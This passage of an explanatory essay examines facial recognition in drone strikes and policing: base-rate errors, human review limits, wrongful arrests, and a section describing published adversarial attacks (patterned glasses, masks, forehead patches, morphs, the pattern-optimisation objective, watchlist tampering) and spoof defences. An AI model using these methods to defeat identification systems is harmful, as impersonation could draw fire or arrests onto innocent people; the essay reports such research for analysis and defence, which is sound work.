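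If the analysts' estimate before the match should have been 20% instead of 80%, a match still means a 99.6% chance that the person is the target if the only alternative is a stranger. The chance falls to 69% if the alternative is the brother, and to 31% if it is the decoy.

It is sometimes unclear whether a strike involves a search or a confirmation. Rosenzweig and Pacholska describe two operations and class both as verification because the force has a particular person in mind. In one, a drone scans an area for person X before a commander orders the attack. In the other, an armed drone has orders to attack person Y when she is alone in a secluded place. Y's case is close to confirmation if there is good reason to expect her there. The search for X is closer to the crowd search because the drone compares one photograph with every face it sees. If X is one of 500 people in the area and nothing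 else singles X out, a match at the drone's original rates is correct about 64% of the time.

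## How can people fool facial recognition on purpose?

The decoy and the disguised target in the last set of calculations both depend on someone deceiving the software. A wanted man may escape if he disguises himself so that the software fails to recognize him, which is called evasion. In impersonation, the software mistakes one person for another, and a force that trusts the match may fire on the wrong person. That decoy might be a volunteer or someone tricked into the role. Impersonation could also protect a fighter if the software matched him to a hostage on a list of people to spare.

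Evading recognition is usually easier than impersonating someone, because any result other than the right name will do, but it can still produce a wrong name. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) notes that software fooled this way typically reports either an unknown person or an incorrect identity. A civilian who wore such make-up for privacy could therefore, in principle, match someone on an army's watchlist, though a high match threshold would make that unlikely.

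### Covered faces, photographs and masks

Covering the face is the simplest method. A balaclava leaves the software almost nothing to compare, but a partial covering is less reliable. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) had 30 people walk along a corridor past a security camera. The software recognised them in 75% of frames when their faces were bare and in 53% when they wore an ordinary disposable mask. It had to recognise someone in seven of ten successive frames before naming them, yet none of the comparison masks, including those printed with random colours or the lower half of someone else's face, hid more than five of the 30 people. The researchers had made recognition easier by digitally adding masks to the reference photographs.

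People can also show the camera a different face, using a printed photograph, a screen or a realistic mask. The target can wear a mask of someone else to avoid a match, or another person can act as a decoy by wearing a mask that resembles the target. Even a poster or life-size cut-out of the target in a window could produce a match, and a weapon that attacked it would endanger anyone nearby.

### Patterns computed to change the template

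A computed pattern covers only part of the face but can greatly change its template. Researchers have put such patterns on glasses, patches, make-up and cloth masks. For evasion, a computer searches for the pattern p that minimises

average over many pictures x of cos( f(x with p), t ).

Here f(x with p) is the template the network computes when the pattern is in the picture, t is the wearer's stored template, and cos is the similarity measure described earlier. For impersonation, t is the other person's template, and the computer maximises the average instead.

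In the earlier toy example, the stored template was (0.6, 0.8), and a new picture of the same man, with the template (0.8, 0.6), scored 0.96 against a threshold of 0.9. Suppose a pattern moves the new template to (0.96, 0.28). His score falls to 0.80, so the system no longer matches him. But if someone else on the watchlist has the template (1, 0), the score against that person is 0.96, and the system reports the wrong man.

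People can also use patterns to attack face detection, the step before recognition. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, altered 20 photographs so that a widely used detector found no face in 19 of them. They did this only with digital images.

A pattern that works on a digital image is often less effective on a real face. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and cameras add errors of their own. When Sharif and colleagues fed altered images directly to a network, changing the pixels of the face by an average of 1.7 colour levels was enough to fool it every time. Printing a pattern and scanning it again introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would overwhelm such a small change. Wearable patterns therefore need stronger colours and have to work across many pictures, so that a small shift in position does not spoil them. They can still fail when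 a turned head hides part of the pattern, cloth bends it, shadows alter its colours or distance blurs it.

Someone trying to fool the system may also not know which software it uses. A pattern exploits how one network arranges its templates, and a network trained differently arranges them differently. In digital tests, one of Zolfi and colleagues' masks cut the average similarity from about 0.7 to 0.065 on the network it was designed for, but only to 0.2 and 0.255 on two others.

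*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the US research organisation RAND, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing about the target program. The test used a simple program that sorted small pictures with 73% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker knew everything about the program, and to 18% when the attacker had to build a substitute from other data. This suggests that keeping a military system secret would help only a little.

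### Experiments with people wearing patterns

In 2016 three researchers on Sharif's team wore printed glasses to try to fool two facial recognition networks, one of which could recognise ten people and the other 143. They had full knowledge of both networks. They stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. In five of the six trials, the networks failed to identify the wearer correctly in 97% to 100% of images. In the sixth, the wearer needed larger frames, and the rate was 80%.

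Impersonation was less reliable. Each wearer tried to pass for two randomly chosen people. When the network just named the most likely person, the attempts succeeded in 16% to 100% of images. When a match had to meet a threshold, two of the six attempts still succeeded every time, two succeeded in 48% and 75% of images, and two never did. A threshold therefore stops some impersonations, and success depends heavily on which two faces are involved. The short lists of people may also have helped the wearers. In digital tests, impersonation with glasses always worked on the two networks with short lists, but only 92% of the time on one trained to recognize 2,622 people.

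The team also fooled Face++, a commercial service whose inner workings they could not see. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each, but again only with digital images and a list of ten people.

In 2021, Zolfi and colleagues tested a cloth mask designed only to evade recognition, and it worked much better than an ordinary mask. In a corridor test, it hid 29 of 30 people, and the software recognised its wearers in fewer than 6% of frames. The team had designed the mask with full knowledge of the recognition network, but it performed about as well when they ran the same footage through other networks. The same pattern worked for nearly everyone without being tailored to the wearer.

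In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) fooled facial recognition with a grey patch on the forehead. They designed it using similarity scores from a network called ArcFace, without access to the network itself. Ten people then walked towards a camera in one-minute recordings, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, an older network that was not used in the design, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

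The pattern itself probably explains only part of what looks like excellent transfer to an unknown system, because FaceNet is also easier to fool by simpler means. In one set of digital tests, a plain grey rectangle on the forehead fooled FaceNet 16% of the time and a piece of another person's forehead fooled it 68% of the time, compared with 2% and 6% for ArcFace. The paper's figures for outdoor daylight are doubtful, because its list of limitations describes the trial as indoor and controlled. ArcFace still recognised the wearer in about a third of frames, which might be enough to identify them if a system combines frames.

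Researchers have since widened the range of disguises. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) replaces the printed patch with a pattern on a phone screen, and reports that this evades recognition better than earlier methods, both on commercial services and with a real camera. Switching to infrared cameras does not remove the problem. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) used patches on volunteers to test both evasion and impersonation against software that uses near-infrared light. Make-up seems less reliable. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a study of face paint, describes transferring such attacks to the real world as challenging.

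### Detecting a fake face

One defence is to check that a real, uncovered face is in front of the camera. Spoof-detection software looks for signs such as the edge of a photograph, the texture of a screen or the shape of a mask. Phones and border gates can run more checks because the person is close by and wants access. They can prompt the person to blink or turn their head, or flash lights at them. A depth sensor can tell a flat picture from a head, and some infrared cameras can help to tell skin from mask material.

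Developers can also train recognition software on examples of attacks, so that it learns to ignore them. Zolfi and colleagues proposed this for their own mask. They also tried digitally pasting a plain blue mask over the patterned one in the corridor footage, which raised recognition from about 6% of frames to 57%. Pasting only works if the software can detect the patterned mask and determine where to place the plain one.

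Testers measure spoof detection with two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the software accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine faces that it rejects as fakes. Adjusting the software's threshold to lower one rate raises the other, as with false and missed matches.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's test of 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 fakes of nine kinds and 21,000 genuine faces. All the algorithms checked for impersonation, and 27 also for evasion. The table gives the lowest percentage of fakes in still images that any algorithm wrongly classified as genuine (APCER), with the percentage of genuine faces wrongly classified as fake (BPCER) held at 1%. NIST did not disclose what some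 of the fakes were.

| Kind of fake | Fakes missed, impersonation | Fakes missed, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 13% | 62% |

The best algorithm differs from row to row, and only a small share of the 82 performed notably well. Errors rise when the edges of a photograph are out of view, which suggests that some software relies more on the frame or the hands holding it than on the face. A stricter threshold catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine faces. To miss only 1% of the type 4 fakes used for impersonation, the best algorithm had to reject 20% of genuine faces.

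Some disguises are designed to fool both facial recognition software and the software that detects spoofing. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes an earlier example, a printed three-dimensional face covering that can evade both at once.

Even perfect detection of spoofing would help more against impersonation than against evasion. A force that knows a face is fake can hold its fire. If it knows only that a man has covered his face, it still does not know who he is, and it learns little from the covering in places where people cover their faces against dust or cold.

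### Distant faces and drones

The people in NIST's test cooperated and stood near the centre of the picture, and the test left out depth sensors, infrared and live challenges, such as asking a person to blink. Someone a drone is following will not comply with such a request. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) explains that small, low-resolution faces also give the software fewer cues.

In *Surveillance Face Anti-spoofing*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well software detects fake faces in surveillance footage. They filmed 101 people behaving naturally in 40 places, including cinemas and car parks, along with fakes that included posters, life-size cut-outs and 232 masks. Their best software missed 11% of fakes and rejected 10% of genuine faces as fake. When they trained it on the better images and tested it on the worst, it missed 19% of fakes. It missed 41% of head-shaped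 masks and whole-head coverings when its training had not included any.

Programs trained on close-range pictures did little better than guessing. Their two error rates averaged 40% to 46%, compared with 50% for guessing. One of these programs had averaged 16% on a different collection of close-range pictures, so a good score at short range is little indication of performance on surveillance footage. The researchers defined "long distance" as more than three metres, which is much closer than most surveillance drones would be.

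Extra sensors could help a drone detect some fakes. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could tell a poster from a head, but would be much less useful against a silicone mask or a pattern printed on glasses. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), a review of drone security, lists depth checks and combined lidar and cameras among the defences against visual spoofing, but describes such defences as having significant limits in practice. It also describes training recognition models on examples of attacks as requiring too much computing power for small drones, although developers could do the training on the ground.

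Distance also makes the software harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues put printed patterns on a Jeep and on the ground along its route, and filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). When they added patterns to the images digitally, detection fell almost to zero in all three programs they tested. Even though the researchers had full knowledge of the programs, the printed patterns disrupted detection only at low altitude and stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve them clearly.

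The RAND team also calculated that a pattern that fooled the software in 99% of frames would still let it identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. They judged that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective. They add that a force can often update its software easily once it notices a particular attack. In a strike, however, the force might not notice until it has hit the wrong person.

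Findings about vehicles may not apply to faces, and a weapon does not stay at one height. As it flies towards a man, both his face and any pattern on it become clearer, so the deception could start to work just as recognition becomes possible. The drone security survey also cites an experiment by Du and colleagues in which physical patterns degraded detection from the air, at varying heights and in varying light. The RAND study covered only hiding things and left decoys for future work, so its reassuring findings do not extend to impersonation, which is more likely than hiding to get a bystander killed.

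Luckey's claim that people can trick the technology is therefore well supported for evasion at short range, including against some networks that the designers of the attacks had not used. A fighter can also evade recognition by pulling a scarf over his face. Researchers have demonstrated impersonation of chosen people, but only indoors, with small groups and known software. It is an inference that this would work against a drone's camera and secret military software, and there appears to be no public case of an enemy using it to draw fire onto someone else.

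### Blended photographs and false watchlist entries

Someone can also tamper with the stored photograph. A morph is a blend of two people's photographs that software may match with either of them. If one of them gets an identity card with the morph on it, the other may be able to use the card. If an army later copied the morph into its watchlist, the software could match it with both the wanted man and the other person in the blend.

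*Ghost Attack* (2026) produces a similar blend with light instead of editing software. It adapts Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion that uses a reflection to make a figure appear, to lay a second face over the wearer's in the camera's view. The attack fooled five recognition models, four methods of detecting morphs and three of detecting spoofs, with varying success. Because the illusion is created between the face and the camera, it seems more practical at a checkpoint than under a moving drone.

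The watchlist may be an easier target than the camera. The Belfer Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard, distinguishes input attacks from poisoning attacks. An input attack alters what the system sees, as patterned glasses do, while poisoning corrupts the system itself, for example through its training data. False watchlist entries have a similar effect to poisoning without changing the network. An intruder might swap two photographs, or an informant might supply a rival's picture under a wanted man's name. The software would then correctly match the rival to his own photograph but report the wanted man's name. Spoof detection would not catch this, because the face in front of the camera is real. A person can also hide by enrolling again under a second name, which Ngan and colleagues mention as a form of evasion.

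*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, for someone who already has access to the computers, cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones, which may fail in real situations. There appears to be no public record of an enemy corrupting a military watchlist in this way, so the danger is inferred. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. Such defence would make it harder for an intruder to swap the photographs, but it would not expose an informant's lie, which analysts could catch only with independent evidence of whom the photograph shows.

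## Can a human check catch a wrong match in time?

The usual safeguard against a wrong match is to have a person check it before anyone fires. Rosenzweig and Pacholska describe keeping a human in the loop as the main way to make up for unreliable software, and probably the only way for now. The check works only if that person can see the mistake, and an operator comparing a wanted man's photograph with a face on a screen is usually unfamiliar with both faces.

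### How well people compare strangers' faces

People are extremely accurate at identifying faces they know, which may be why they underestimate how hard it is to identify strangers. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) puts the average person's error rate for unfamiliar faces at 20% to 30%.

Professional experience does not necessarily make people better at matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 passport officers at their desks in Sydney. The officers compared students standing in front of them with photographs shown on a laptop for ten seconds each. They wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of those that showed someone else. Real impostors would have been harder to catch, because the test photographs were only days old and the experimenter had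 to choose each false one from just 17 students of the same sex.

On a standard test of face matching, the officers did no better than the general public, and long-serving officers did no better than recent recruits. One likely reason is that they rarely find out whether their decisions were right. Someone who approves strikes may not find out either, unless the force identifies the dead.

Specialist training and natural talent make more difference. The table combines results from Towler and colleagues with those from *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015). The reviewers are passport staff with limited training, the examiners are specialists who compare faces in detail, and the super-recognisers are people with exceptional natural ability.

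| Test | Untrained people | Reviewers | Examiners | Super-recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a person among eight similar faces, or say that he is absent | 46–48% | 48% | 69% | 76% |
| Compare pairs of pictures showing face and body | 82% | not tested | 90% | 97% |
| International test for forensic staff, 20 hard pairs | 76% | not tested | 91% | 88% |

Some groups were very small, with seven examiners in the first test and seven super-recognisers in the first two. The last row shows how often someone would give a higher "same person" rating to a random pair of pictures of one person than to a random pair of different people, not the share of correct answers. Guessing would score 50%.

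Ten facial recognition programs averaged 88% on that last test, about the same as the human experts. Forensic laboratories, where two to seven people worked on a joint answer, reached 97%. People and software also make different mistakes, so combining them can help. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* found that one examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. That gain comes from merging two separate judgements, and an operator's judgement is no longer separate if they see the word "match" before looking at the face.

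### When the software has already chosen the face

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* describes experiments in which people compared pairs of faces already labelled on screen, with words such as "same" or "different". Most of the labels were correct, but people made more mistakes when a label was wrong. No lives depended on their answers, so a soldier might look more carefully, but he might also trust the label more if the system had been right for months.

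Accurate software can make a human check less reliable, because a reviewer who almost never sees a wrong match is more likely to let one through. White and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people became worse at spotting mismatched faces when only 10% of the pairs were mismatches.

The wrong matches are also unusually hard to spot. A search reports the faces that score highest against the target's photograph, so a false match will resemble him, at least by the software's measure. The closest look-alike among 10,000 people will usually resemble him more than the closest among ten. Researchers use this to make tests difficult. *Selecting police super-recognisers*, for example, used facial recognition software to choose the non-matching faces.

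The eight-face test in the table shows the effect. Software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight most similar to an applicant. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Reviewers had 18 seconds per list and got more than half of the lists wrong. They did badly even when the applicant was not in the list. The researchers attribute this to the size of the database, which gave the software better look-alikes than a person could have found in a small collection.

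Some false matches will still be obvious to a person, because humans and software disagree about which faces are similar. A check therefore removes some errors, and the number it removes matters a great deal. The drone in the earlier example scanned 10,000 people for one man and produced about ten false matches for every 0.9 correct ones. Suppose a reviewer rejects 6% of correct matches, as the passport officers did.

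| Check | False matches approved | Correct matches approved | Chance that an approved match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Reviewer accepts 14% of false matches | 1.4 | 0.85 | 38% |
| Reviewer accepts half of false matches | 5 | 0.85 | 14% |

The middle row uses the passport officers' rate, which they achieved with the person standing in front of them. Even at that rate, most approved matches would be wrong.

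### A commander who acts at once

Rosenzweig and Pacholska use their two drone operations, against persons X and Y, to test the value of the human check. In scenario A, the commander of a unit on the ground orders the attack after the match. In scenario B, the drone attacks by itself.

But if the unit in scenario A acts immediately on the match, without further confirmation, the two scholars see no legal difference between the scenarios. The risk of error is also the same, since a commander who simply passes on the software's answer cannot correct it.

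Scenario A becomes safer only if the unit can corroborate the match. Soldiers nearby might notice that the man is too tall, or that he walks without the limp recorded in his file. Getting close enough to see this may expose them to fire, and waiting may let the target escape. Rosenzweig and Pacholska would weigh those risks against the threat he poses and the chance of striking later. If the threat is not immediate and another opportunity is likely, they say, doubt about his identity may require the commander to call off the attack.

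### Where the 97.53% figure comes from

They also suggest that forces could drop the human check when the images are good and the software's "confirmation rate" is higher than human accuracy, which they put at 97.53%. They argue that there seems to be no need for another safeguard in that case, especially when timing is crucial. In poor conditions they want a person involved, at least until software outperforms people there too.

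Their source is a 2017 trade report, Biometric Update's *Ping An Technology developing AI face recognition technology with record results*. Ping An's software had scored 99.60% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. The article compares this with 97.53% for humans but gives no source for the human figure.

The number appears to come from an academic experiment published in 2009. Online workers looked at 6,000 pairs of pictures from the same collection, half of them showing one person twice, and the researchers averaged ten people's answers for each pair. The averaged answers were 99.20% accurate with whole photographs and 97.53% accurate when the researchers blacked out nearly everything except the face. When they hid the face instead, people still scored 94.27% from clothes, hair and background.

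The human benchmark on *Labeled Faces in the Wild* pools the answers of ten people, so it doesn't measure how well one soldier would do. The pictures were also easy. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, who took them from news articles, acknowledge that few show a face from above or below, or in very poor light. Some of the faces were famous, so the people comparing them may have recognised them. Researchers who built a harder version say the pairs of different people were chosen at random, so most were easy to tell apart. The creators say on the collection's website that they did not intend it for vetting commercial software before deployment.

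Even in a better experiment, accuracy on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs would be the wrong measure for a strike. Software that was exactly 97.53% accurate on both kinds of pair would falsely match 2.47% of strangers. In the crowd of 10,000, it would produce about 247 false matches, and a match would be right 0.4% of the time. If the drone were instead confirming the identity of a man who was already 80% likely to be the target, and the only alternative was an unrelated stranger, a match would be right about 99.4% of the time.

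The reasoning also has a gap, because a person's check can still improve the results of more accurate software if the person and the software tend to make different mistakes.

### Tired soldiers

Rosenzweig and Pacholska are more persuasive about fatigue. They note that exhausted soldiers make more mistakes in the confusion of battle while software does not tire, and they ask whether a system with a high threshold might be safer than a human making the final decision. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, Stanley (2026) recalled intelligence analysts who typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Engineers on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, set out to relieve them with software that would alert them when something of interest appeared. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* supports the concern about long shifts, citing studies in which people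 became considerably worse at spotting mismatches during a single long session.

Software doesn't tire, but it is limited by the image it gets and may repeat the same mistake in every frame, whereas a rested colleague might notice a tired analyst's error. Fatigue is at least as good a reason to shorten shifts and add a second reviewer as it is to remove the reviewer. Equipment layout also matters. Stanley said faster alerts were not enough for analysts who had to swivel between eight disconnected screens.

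### Hours and seconds

Trained examiners lose their advantage when they have to hurry. In one test that Towler and colleagues describe, examiners did no better than students when they saw a pair of faces for two seconds, and did better only when they had 30 seconds. Examiners work through the face feature by feature, so on the international forensic test they reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on 20 comparisons, or about 26 minutes each.

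Super-recognisers did well even at two seconds, so an armed force might want them at its screens. Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016), in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, found that four such officers in London also performed far above normal on degraded images. But Towler and colleagues found that super-recognisers leaned towards answering "same person", and that many of their errors were wrong "same person" answers given with high confidence. In a strike, such an error could kill the wrong person. The examiners made no such errors, and called nearly 10% of comparisons inconclusive, an answer super-recognisers hardly ever gave. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, also found that super-recognisers' judgements clustered at the confident end of the scale.

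An analyst with hours to check a match can also look for independent evidence, such as where the man's phone was last night, while an operator with seconds sees only the blurred face that the software judged. Looking at the same picture again cannot improve the odds of a correct identification nearly as much as independent evidence can. In the crowd example, a match alone is right 8% of the time. One independent clue that is 20 times as likely to turn up if the man is the target as if he is not raises that to 64%, and a second such clue raises it to 97%.

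Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-assisted attack, describes an analyst who has only three minutes to review a man's file, skips part of the evidence and confirms the system's rating. The story shows how a human check could become a formality, but it is not evidence of how often this happens.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses raised the same concern in Congress on 16 September 2026. They said human approval may not be enough, because AI shortens the time in which anyone can intervene. This was apparently the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Most of the witnesses came from human rights groups and research institutes. They discussed military AI in general and did not measure anyone's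 performance, but the two-second test gives their warning some support in the case of faces.

Some proposals would set standards for the human check as well as require one. In a 2026 letter to Congress that ARI, an advocacy group, helped to organise, the signatories asked that operators have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". A bill that three members of the House introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill's text, *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), limits that duty to the first five years after enactment. An operator with seconds to decide could meet that requirement only if someone had already gathered the second source and it still applied to the person now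 in view.

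## Why is police investigation treated differently, and is it safer?

Much of the argument for treating police investigation differently is that detectives usually have hours to check a face match, while an operator with a weapon ready does not. In an investigation, a match is only a lead. Other evidence can overturn it before anyone acts, and a court examines the case before anyone is punished. If police still arrest the wrong person, they can release him and the city can compensate him, but neither is possible for someone a missile has killed.

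Luckey's praise for police use makes most sense if these protections work. Many US police forces include them in their written policies, but officers did not use them in several cases that led to wrongful arrests.

### From the crime image to the arrest

Since April 2022, a written policy in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, has treated facial recognition search results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to reach their own conclusion about who the person is before they act. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a man whom the city's police wrongly accused, quotes the policy.

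Police start with a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, often a frame from a security camera. An operator submits it to software that searches a large collection, usually of mugshots and driving licence photographs, and returns a candidate list of the most similar faces. The list may contain dozens or even hundreds of people. At most one of them is the culprit, and if the culprit is not in the collection, all of them are innocent.

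An examiner should then compare the candidates with the probe image and rule out those who differ. Detroit police introduced three independent sign-offs, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). If a candidate remains, the detective looks for evidence that does not depend on the person's face, such as phone records or card payments. Enough such evidence gives police probable cause, the standard for an arrest in the United States. The detective can then ask a judge for a warrant, and should disclose any evidence that suggests the candidate is innocent.

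Police have to rely mainly on other evidence because the image collections they search are so large. FACES, a database that at least 196 agencies could search in 2022, held over 38.5 million images, most of them of people with no connection to any given crime. With one false match per million comparisons, a search would produce about 38 false matches on average, so the software will nearly always find somebody who resembles the person they are looking for.

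Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong* quotes a more explicit rule from police in Orlando, also in Florida. Under that rule, a search result is not a "positive identification", the standard that armed forces must meet before they fire. It is not probable cause either, so a face match alone is too weak even for an arrest.

Rules like these leave a lot undefined. The ACLU complains, for example, that the Jacksonville Beach policy does not specify how good a probe image must be, what counts as corroboration, or what officers must tell a judge about the software.

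### Robert Williams and the photo line-up

In 2018 a thief took watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Software flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photo as a likely match for the man in the security video. According to FindBiometrics' *Detroit Police Change FRT Policies After Wrongful Arrest Settlement*, police showed his photo and five others to a loss-prevention worker, who wrongly chose him. They arrested him at his home in January 2020 and held him for about thirty hours.

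The line-up added little independent evidence to the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the thief. Police normally choose the other faces in a line-up for their resemblance to the suspect, so an innocent look-alike is likely to resemble the culprit more closely than any of them do.

Suppose a witness picks the culprit 80% of the time when his photograph is in the line-up. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect one time in six, identifying the suspect multiplies the odds that he is guilty by 4.8 (0.8 ÷ 1/6). If the suspect was found by facial recognition, and his resemblance to the culprit raises the chance of a mistaken pick to one in two, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.6. An officer who treats the identification as independent confirmation of the facial recognition match will greatly overrate it.

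The magistrate's review did not catch the mistake either. Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU also says the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing it.

*Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reported that Detroit settled in June 2024 and agreed to pay him $300,000. Besides a face match, Detroit police now need independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they can hold a line-up. The ACLU of Michigan lists further terms, including an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. Police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers when they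 have used it, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Detroit's searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Stricter rules probably explain part of the fall, and bad publicity may also have contributed. The figure does not measure how many useful leads the city gave up.

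### Robert Dillon's seven months

The Jacksonville Beach lawsuit concerning Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman, describes in unusual detail how the checks can fail one after another. These are his lawyers' allegations, and the police may dispute them.

In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen. The man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant in the county sheriff's office ran a search and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". That figure was a similarity score, not a probability. According to the complaint, the sergeant did not mention how many other candidates the software had returned.

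The investigating officer called Dillon the same day. Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and had never been to Jacksonville Beach. He also described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager had told the officer that the suspect was a regular customer.

The officer still put Dillon's photograph in a line-up for the manager, who had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. She said she was 100% sure it was him. Two days later, a search of licence plate readers found no trace of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. The investigation was then inactive for six months. When the officer applied for a warrant in July 2024, he left out the phone call, the licence plate search and the distance to Fort Myers. A judge signed it the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors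 later dropped the charges.

If this account is right, the officer had more than seven months between the match and the warrant and already had the evidence that should have stopped him, so more time would not have helped. He used those months to build a case around the match, and the judge saw only the evidence that supported it.

### Angela Lipps and other recent cases

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to identify Angela Lipps, a Tennessee resident, as a bank fraud suspect. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, and nearly six months in custody altogether. *Facial Recognition Error Jails Innocent Woman* (2026) reports that her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the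 fraud. The case ended on Christmas Eve, after investigators reviewed those records.

Lipps is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Her case is simpler than Dillon's because ordinary bank records cleared her and nobody had checked them before the arrest.

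In August 2025 Orlando police arrested Beau Burgess after a facial recognition search that relied on a decades-old mugshot. A hotel employee picked him from a line-up, and the state attorney eventually dropped the case. Jacksonville's sheriff's office had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina over a car theft, in a case that also involved a line-up built around the match. The office held him for nearly three months, and prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026.

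### How often police skip the checks

The latest public count, reported in the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), is 15 people wrongly arrested in the United States because police relied on an incorrect facial recognition match. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a line-up.

The true number is higher. Dillon's lawyers do not list Jason Killinger, whom Reno police arrested after a casino's software matched him (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). They also omit a man in another Jacksonville case, whom Payne (2026) calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Other people may never learn that software led the police to them. Nobody publishes how many arrests begin with a face match, so there is no way to calculate an error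 rate from the count.

In January 2025 the Washington Post reported on records from 23 police departments. Fifteen of them had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases breaking the department's own rules. The Post chose departments with detailed records, so the proportion may not be typical, and it does not measure the share of matches that went unchecked.

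The AI Incident Database's entry on that investigation includes Florence, Kentucky, among the police departments it lists. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 over a forged cheque, is now suing a Florence detective. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective immunity.

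The ruling means that officers may have to answer in court for not following what many departments treat as an internal guideline, but it came two years after the arrest. The judge thought there was good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. As in Dillon's case, review before the arrest depended on the honesty of the officer seeking the arrest.

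### Live cameras in London

Police also put facial recognition to fast uses, some of which have a better record than the slow ones. London's Metropolitan Police mount cameras on vans and lampposts, compare passers-by with a watchlist and send officers to speak to anyone who matches.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every operation from 6 January to 16 October. The operations scanned about 4.65 million faces against watchlists of mostly 17,000 to 19,000 people. They produced roughly 2,880 alerts and led to about 1,500 arrests. Officers confirmed 17 of the alerts as false, or about one per 270,000 faces scanned.

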